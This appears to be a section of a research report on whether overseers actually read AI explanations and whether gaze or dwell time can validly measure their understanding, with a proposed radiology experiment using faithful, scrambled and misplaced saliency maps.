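Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with less time to revise a first answer usually relied on the AI less, perhaps because they ran out of time and kept that answer. The effect of a deadline therefore depends partly on whether the overseer forms an opinion before seeing the AI's advice.

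Neither Rosbach's nor Swaroop's team recorded gaze. Their results show how far people followed the advice under time pressure, but not whether they skipped the explanations. A pathologist who changed their estimate to be closer to the AI's may have examined the cells the AI had marked, or looked only at its number.

### Skipping explanations without a deadline

People also skip explanations when they have no time limit. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than 5 seconds on the explanation.

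The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. The test probably overstates how often people skip explanations, because it used the easiest case in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across all cases, people took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, so they seem to have read explanations mainly when they had a reason to, such as the AI disagreeing.

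Final answers given within 2 seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Difficult cases take longer and produce more errors, as in the two rows for the careful reader in the diffusion example, so this difference is not evidence that careful reading does harm. A fair comparison would need quick and slow answers to equally hard cases.

The form of the explanation also affected how long people took. Compared with seeing only the AI's suggestion, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights in the data table, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with text, although all three gave the importance of each factor. Spillner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to length and complexity. The extra time did not reliably help people to recognise bad advice. The text was persuasive to participants without AI experience but barely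 helped them to tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong and they were right.

Long response times can accompany overreliance. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that when more depended on their decisions, people deliberated longer and tended to defer more to incorrect AI advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to answer after extremely persuasive explanations, but the differences in response time between types of explanation did not correspond to differences in accuracy.

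Response times also depend heavily on when timing starts. In the latter study, the explanations appeared word by word, and timing began only once they were complete. Anyone who read along had finished most of the reading by then, so these response times can't be compared with page times that include reading.

### Page times in a study of AI-written explanations

Websites and hospital software can log the time from when a page opens to when the user answers. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) logged these times in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a study of seven interpretability visualisations, including saliency maps and feature-importance charts. They showed each one to 128 people, once by itself and once with an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale.

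Before collecting data, Truss and colleagues stated that they would not treat page time as a measure of cognitive load. Page time included the time people spent entering their ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab while it was being recorded.

The results suggest that this was wise. The median page time rose by only 6.4%, from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, and the estimated effect was not significant (p = 0.092). An earlier sample of 63 people had used the same questionnaire and visualisations, but with explanations written by an older language model. In that sample, the median time rose in every scenario, by 80% to 158%. Someone with data from only one sample would have concluded that the explanations took either a lot of work to read or almost none, depending on the sample. Yet self-rated understanding rose by similar amounts, 0.43 points in the earlier sample and 0.35 in the later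 one.

Truss and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The older model's texts may have been longer or harder to read, or the earlier participants may have read more of the page.

One of the seven displays, a heatmap of a circuit board with an explanation of about 200 words, makes the second possibility plausible. In the later sample, the median time on the page with the explanation was 14.8 seconds, including the ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds for the heatmap alone. Bai's most hurried readers read 192 words a minute, or about 47 words in 14.8 seconds, so at least half of the participants can't have read the whole text at anything like that speed. They may still have found the one sentence they needed, since the explanation had headings. But this display also had the largest average increase in self-rated understanding, 0.53 points. Much of that increase may come from participants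 who did read the text, which could be checked by comparing each participant's page times and ratings.

### What logs can show about overseers at work

Overseers at work often have less time than the participants in these studies. Shin and colleagues found that South Korean radiologists averaged 13.3 seconds per chest X-ray with AI. At 192 words a minute, a person can read about 43 words in that time, with none left to look at the X-ray. An explanation as long as the one for the circuit board would take too long to read. Pathologists are also under time pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that it usually comes from the number of cases and not from a countdown. A pathologist can spend a minute on a difficult slide and make up the time on the next ten, which was impossible in their experiment.

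Logs can show that an approval came too fast for anyone to have read the display. Suppose a hospital adds a 60-word explanation to each AI finding. Reading the explanation takes about 19 seconds at 192 words a minute, and about 9 seconds at twice that speed. An overseer who opens the page and approves the finding after 3 seconds has not read the explanation, unless they saw it earlier or on another screen. For an attribution graph, the minimum time depends on how many labels the overseer must read to answer the question. If each label takes one 250-millisecond fixation and 50 milliseconds to move to the next, reading thirty labels takes 9 seconds, not counting any time spent reasoning about them.

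This doesn't work for heatmaps, because a single fixation may be enough to notice a bright patch. For any kind of display, an unusually long time doesn't prove that the overseer was studying it, because they may have been interrupted, for example by a phone call.

Spillner's results show that a fast approval can be correct, but a hospital can't count an unread explanation as a safeguard. If most approvals come too fast for anyone to have read the explanations, the explanations contribute little to oversight, however clear they are.

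The reason for a change in reading times is harder to find from logs. Shin's radiologists were 1.5 seconds faster on average with AI than without. The AI may have given them better evidence, or they may have been willing to decide on less. To tell which happened using the diffusion model, researchers need to know which answers were right, and hospitals often learn this months later or never. Logs also contain fast guesses and lapses of attention, and *The Dynamics of Functional Brain Networks* (2015) cites work suggesting that EZ-diffusion performs poorly when some responses are of these kinds.

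Researchers commonly remove very fast responses. Swaroop and colleagues, for instance, excluded people who spent less than 3 seconds on at least three puzzles. That is reasonable in a study of how people reason with advice, but a hospital that filtered its logs this way would discard the cases it most needs to know about.

If the software records an overseer's own verdict before it reveals the AI's, as in Spillner's study, researchers can separate the time spent on the AI's output from the time spent on the case. The software can also hide the heatmap until the overseer clicks on it. An overseer who never clicks has certainly not used the heatmap, but the extra step may deter some who would have glanced at a heatmap already on the screen.

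## What a study would need to validate these measures

A hospital might use gaze or timing to detect which AI explanations a radiologist had misunderstood, without interrupting anyone with questions. It would first need evidence that the measure tracks understanding. In the usual procedure, described in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), researchers give people the test, independently measure the same people on what the test is supposed to predict, and correlate the two.

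A high correlation is not enough, because a test can also fail by correlating too highly with measures of something else, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) explain in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. In one of their examples, three parts of a 1930s test of social intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These results gave little reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability.

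Gaze can also reflect things other than understanding. Van der Sluis and van den Broek (2023), in *Feedback beyond accuracy*, tracked 30 people reading 18 news articles. Eye movements explained 50% of the variance in how comprehensible people found the articles, but also 30% of the variance in how interesting they found them. *Modeling Learner-Technology Interaction Through Multilevel Gaze Transition Dynamics to Inform Usability* (2026) notes that frequent fixations on an area can mean either interest or difficulty. With a heatmap, frequent fixations could also come from surprise or clutter on the screen.

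A third factor can also produce the correlation. *Eye Movements during Silent and Oral Reading in a Regular Orthography* found that people who scored higher on comprehension spent less time reading a text silently (a correlation of −0.49), but this relationship almost disappeared when the study controlled for reading speed (a standardised coefficient of 0.06).

A measure for overseers therefore has to predict results on an independent test of understanding, with the same kinds of people and conditions as in the hospital where it would be used. It must also respond more strongly to understanding than to interest, surprise or clutter. In *From Scores to Strategies*, a position paper on tests of how well people read charts, Schnizer (2026) argues that gaze must also explain something that correct answers and response times do not.

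### A test that medical knowledge can't solve

The choice of test matters because tests with the same name can measure different things. Lee, Godwin and colleagues (2024), in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, report that two standard tests of reading comprehension correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15 in their earlier studies. A gaze measure could predict scores on one and not the other. Lee and colleagues also cite research in which college students answered 44% to 47% of one test's questions correctly without reading the passages, when guessing would have given 20%.

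Radiologists could answer many questions about an AI system without using its heatmap. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) examined whether radiologists' descriptions of misclassified scans gave grounds for rejecting the AI's output. Their 36 radiologists saw 20 lung scans, five of which the AI had misclassified. Detecting such errors is close to an overseer's real job, but a good radiologist may find them from the scan alone.

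A forward prediction test can avoid this. Suppose researchers train two versions of a program that looks for nodules on chest X-rays. Version L relies on shadows in the lung, and version M, like the model in the earlier example, relies on a text marker. The researchers confirm this by covering the shadows and the marker in turn.

In each trial, a radiologist sees an X-ray that contains both a suspicious shadow and the marker, so both versions report a nodule. A saliency map appears beside it. The radiologist studies the display and presses a key to replace it with a new patient's X-ray, which contains either a shadow or the marker, but not both. The radiologist then predicts whether the same version will report a nodule.

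Someone who always expects the program to respond to shadows will be right about version L and wrong about version M, so they will score 50% if the two are equally common. Only the map shows which version produced the output. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a similar purpose for its saliency maps, which were meant to let people tell whether the AI's output came from an appropriate area of the image.

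The radiologists need a reason to expect the program to change between trials. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports a study in which participants were told they would be trying out several AI programs. In fact there were none, and the researchers had written all the results themselves to control which ones were wrong. A similar but true explanation would work here.

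The study should report scores for the two versions separately. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), a study with 631 participants, saliency maps helped people predict a model's output when the model was wrong but hindered them when it was right. The maps seem to have made people more willing to believe the AI could be mistaken. Radiologists who simply became more suspicious would likewise do better on version M and worse on version L, so their average might not change.

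### Faithful, scrambled, misplaced and missing maps

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* shows why the comparison needs several kinds of map. Three radiologists assessed 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already seen the scans, and nobody tested whether a meaningless heatmap would have produced the same gains. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance*, whether saliency maps appear useful depends heavily on what researchers compare them with.

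Each radiologist should therefore see four kinds of display in random order. A faithful map marks what the version relied on. A misplaced map marks something it did not use, such as the lung shadow when version M produced the output. A scrambled map has patches of the same number, size and colour, but in positions unrelated to the trained program. The fourth display replaces the map with a plain copy of the X-ray, to measure how long people look at that part of the screen when there is no map.

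The scrambled map comes from a test of explanation methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which destroys what a model has learned. A method that explains the model should then produce a very different map, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced practically the same maps as before. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using a model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, so a person looking at the map could easily have taken it for a real explanation.

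Researchers still use this check, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). In the radiology study, the explanation method has to pass it, because otherwise the faithful and scrambled maps would look alike. The researchers can then use the map from the randomised program as the scrambled map, after matching its patches to those of the faithful one.

People may respond to a scrambled map much as they do to a real one. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine and showed them a model's verdict. Workers followed the verdict 78.7% of the time when the words that mattered most to the model were highlighted, and 73.4% of the time when the highlights were random. Even random highlights significantly increased trust compared with the verdict alone.

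Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found something similar with written explanations in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. One group received useful explanations, another received explanations with no new information, and a third received none. People rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those with useful ones made smaller errors on a later test than those with empty ones. The paper also describes a study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did.

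The effect is not universal. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people trusted systems without explanations most, and low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system. But because empty explanations sometimes gain people's trust, researchers can't assume that a radiologist who studies a heatmap calmly has learned anything from it.

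### Readers, deadlines and predictions made in advance

The study could recruit 20 radiologists and 20 trainees. Each would complete 96 trials over two sessions, with 12 trials for each kind of display in each session. This workload is realistic because the laypeople in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* needed about an hour for the instructions, a qualification test and 60 trials.

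One session would limit each display to 12 seconds, and the other would have no limit. Half the participants would start with the timed session, because people who start with it may keep hurrying in the untimed one. The researchers would analyse radiologists and trainees separately. If radiologists look at maps more briefly and also predict better, dwell time will correlate with understanding across the whole sample, even if it doesn't distinguish good from bad readings by the same person.

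Before collecting data, the researchers would publish their predictions, the exact measure, the rules for excluding data and the threshold above which a dwell time counts as long. They could set the threshold with a separate group of pilot participants. Choosing it after collecting the main study's data would make the measure look better than it is, because some threshold will separate successes from failures by chance.

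The study also has to state in advance whether longer looking should indicate better or worse understanding. *The interference effect of low-relevant animated elements on digital picturebook comprehension* reports that preschoolers who spent a larger share of their time looking at relevant parts of a story's pictures understood it better, while those who spent more on irrelevant parts understood it less well. A researcher who could choose the direction afterwards could present either result as a success. The published prediction could, for example, be that long dwell on the map indicates a failure to understand it.

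### Results that would support or sink the measure

The table shows the results to expect if radiologists use the maps and dwell time reflects their understanding of the program, and those to expect if dwell time reflects only how easy the picture is to read.

| Display | Correct predictions | Dwell if it reflects insight | Dwell if it reflects legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | Well above 50% | Longer before wrong predictions | Unrelated to predictions |
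| Scrambled map | About 50% | Longer than on faithful maps | Same as on faithful maps |
| Misplaced map | Below 50% | Same as on faithful maps | Same as on faithful maps |
| Plain copy of the X-ray | About 50% | Baseline only | Baseline only |

The comparison between faithful and scrambled maps matters most. If radiologists predict the program's output well after seeing faithful maps and at chance after seeing scrambled ones, but look at both for equally long, dwell time measures how easy the maps are to read, not how well radiologists understand the program. Some radiologists might look only briefly at a scrambled map because they immediately see it is useless. Asking how confident they are in each prediction would reveal this, but a short dwell time would still not show that they knew what the program would do.

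Misplaced maps check the prediction test. If radiologists score well below 50% with them, they are relying on the maps rather than guessing. Misplaced maps can't separate the two accounts, because a misplaced map for version M looks just like a faithful map for version L, so gaze should be the same on both.

To conclude that the times are equal, the researchers need an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers. They concluded that there was practically no effect only if at least 95% of the estimated probability fell within such a margin. In one comparison, written explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but only 35% of the probability fell within the margin, so a useful effect remained possible.

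A longer dwell on scrambled maps would not settle the matter either, because people may look longer at patches in odd places out of surprise. Faithful maps for version M provide a check, since a radiologist will also be surprised to see a text marker highlighted. If dwell is just as long on these maps when people go on to predict correctly, it reflects surprise. To test for clutter, researchers can add faint extra colour to half of the maps without changing the main patch. They can also ask participants how interesting each case was. If surprise, clutter or interest changes dwell as much as a failure to understand does, a long dwell can't be taken as a sign of failure.

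The measure would also fail for use with busy radiologists if it worked only for trainees or only without a deadline. It should also improve on response time. *Visual guidance patterns and comprehension mechanisms in children's nonlinear picture book reading* shows how to test this. Age and reading ability explained 32.1% of the variation in how well children understood a picture book, and adding four gaze measures raised this to 58.4%. Gaze shifts between regions contributed most. The radiology study would start with response time and experience, then add dwell. It should also check the result on new participants, since adding variables always improves the fit to the original data.

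### Most flagged readings may be fine

Even a measure that passes these tests can mislead a hospital about individual readings. In an invented example, radiologists misunderstand the map in 30% of readings. Long dwell flags 70% of these failures, but also 40% of the successes. Out of 1,000 readings:

failures flagged = 300 × 0.7 = 210

successes flagged = 700 × 0.4 = 280

share of flagged readings that are failures = 210 / (210 + 280) = 43%

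A flagged reading is therefore more likely to be a success than a failure. The flag still carries some information, because only 90 of the 510 unflagged readings (18%) are failures. A hospital with time to review only some readings would do well to start with the flagged ones, but a flag does not prove a misunderstanding.

The share of flagged readings that are failures also depends on how common failures are. If only 10% of readings fail, the same measure flags 70 failures and 360 successes, so the share is 16%. A study like the one above would overstate the value of a flag if its maps were harder to understand than those in ordinary work. Its X-rays are also unusual, because every display shows a suspicious shadow. In the radiology experiment of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, only 7 of 50 chest X-rays showed a lesion. A hospital would need to test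 the measure on a similar mix of cases before relying on it.

### When a second measure helps

Suppose a second measure is exactly as accurate as dwell, and the hospital reviews only readings flagged by both. If their errors are independent, both measures flag 300 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 147 failures and 700 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 112 successes. The share of failures among the flagged readings rises from 43% to 57%, but the hospital now misses 153 of the 300 failures, compared with 90 when it used dwell alone.

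Independence here means that a long dwell doesn't make the second flag more likely, either among successful readings or among failures. Fixation count wouldn't meet this condition, because dwell time is the number of fixations multiplied by their average duration. A radiologist who lingers on an interesting map will usually have both a long dwell and a high count.

Suppose that, among the readings dwell has already flagged, the second measure also flags 90% of the failures and 75% of the successes. Both measures then flag 189 failures and 210 successes, so failures make up 47% of the jointly flagged readings, only slightly more than the 43% for dwell alone. If the two measures always agreed, the share would stay at 43%.

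Campbell and Fiske recommend combining methods that are as different as possible, because measures obtained in the same way share the same errors. For example, two gaze measures will both be wrong if the tracker is misaligned. Dwell time would be better paired with an occasional question, such as which part of the image the program relied on. The question interrupts the radiologist, but the hospital could ask it only after flagged readings.

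### Drift, blurred edges and lost recordings

An eye tracker's calibration can drift when people move. In *Eye-Tracking Data in the Exploration of Students' Engagement with Representations in Mathematics*, Nedaei, Säljö and colleagues (2025) recorded three students reading a mathematics document and did not let them take notes, because this would have upset the calibration. But radiologists at work can't avoid looking down or turning to another screen.

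Drift shifts every recorded fixation in the same direction, so recording more trials does not average it out. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, a drift of 1 degree is about 10 millimetres. If fixations are spread evenly over an area of interest 30 millimetres wide, a sideways shift of that size moves a third of them outside it. The researchers can show a dot before each trial, check how far the recorded gaze is from it, and recalibrate when the error is too large. They can also leave a wide gap between the scan and the map, so that a small drift does not move recorded fixations onto the wrong picture.

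Diffuse heatmaps pose a different problem because they have no edges. Suppose a round patch fades from its centre along a bell curve. An area of interest that includes everything at least a fifth as bright as the centre is 2.3 times as large as one that includes everything at least half as bright, so it will collect more dwell time by chance. A scrambled map with sharper patches could therefore differ from a faithful one in dwell time just because of where the researchers drew the boundary.

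Dividing dwell time by area does not solve this. One of Nedaei's students spent 8.5 seconds on a figure and 8.9 seconds on a formula. After division by area, the formula seemed to have received 1.8 times as much attention, because the figure's area included a lot of blank space that people rarely look at. The uncoloured part of a heatmap has the same problem. It is safer to count dwell time on the whole map, which is the same size in every condition, and to report results for the bright patch at two or three boundaries.

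Eye trackers also lose some recordings. Laborde and colleagues list blinks, drooping eyelids, head movements and reflections from glasses among the causes. In the invented example, a tracker that loses 20% of readings at random leaves 240 of the 300 failures. Long dwell flags 70% of these, or 168, which is 56% of all failures. A study that reports only the 70% therefore overstates the share of failures a hospital would detect. Losses may also be more common in one group, as they were among senior doctors in the intensive care study, so researchers should report them separately for radiologists and trainees.

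### Why more trials are not the same as more people

Forty participants with 24 faithful maps each provide 960 readings, but these are not 960 independent pieces of evidence. Some people look at everything for longer, and some understand most maps. A standard correction for estimating an overall average or percentage is

effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of people, m the number of readings per person, and ρ the correlation between readings by the same person. With ρ = 0.1, the 960 readings are worth about 291 independent ones. Eighty people with 12 readings each would also provide 960, but these would be worth about 457.

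The correction matters less when comparing faithful and scrambled maps, because each person sees both and is compared with themselves. Extra trials are more useful for that comparison. The images need similar treatment, since everyone may find the same X-ray confusing. Lukassen and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each case its own difficulty level. The radiology study would need to do this for both cases and people, or a few unusual X-rays could produce a result that disappears with new ones.

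### Overseers who know that they are being watched

Gaze recordings can reveal private information as well as whether someone looked at a heatmap. According to Laborde and colleagues, eye movements differ enough between people to identify them biometrically. Researchers have also found distinctive patterns in early Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, ADHD and autism. If a hospital stored raw recordings of its radiologists' gaze, someone might therefore be able to infer their health. The hospital could reduce this risk by keeping only the dwell time for each map, but researchers could then no longer check whether the software had calculated those times correctly.

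Monitoring may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The 91 participants in Lee's study read more slowly and made more and longer fixations when the questions demanded better comprehension, so people can adapt their gaze to what a task requires. Radiologists who believe their employer regards short dwell times as careless could rest their eyes on the heatmap while thinking about something else, or they could look away sooner if long dwell times trigger a review.

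Researchers can test for this by adding a third session in which half the participants know how the flag works and earn a small bonus for each reading that isn't flagged. If those participants are flagged less often but don't make better predictions, a hospital should not use the measure to monitor its staff. Designers could still use it to compare heatmaps in studies where participants have nothing to gain by moving their eyes in a particular way.
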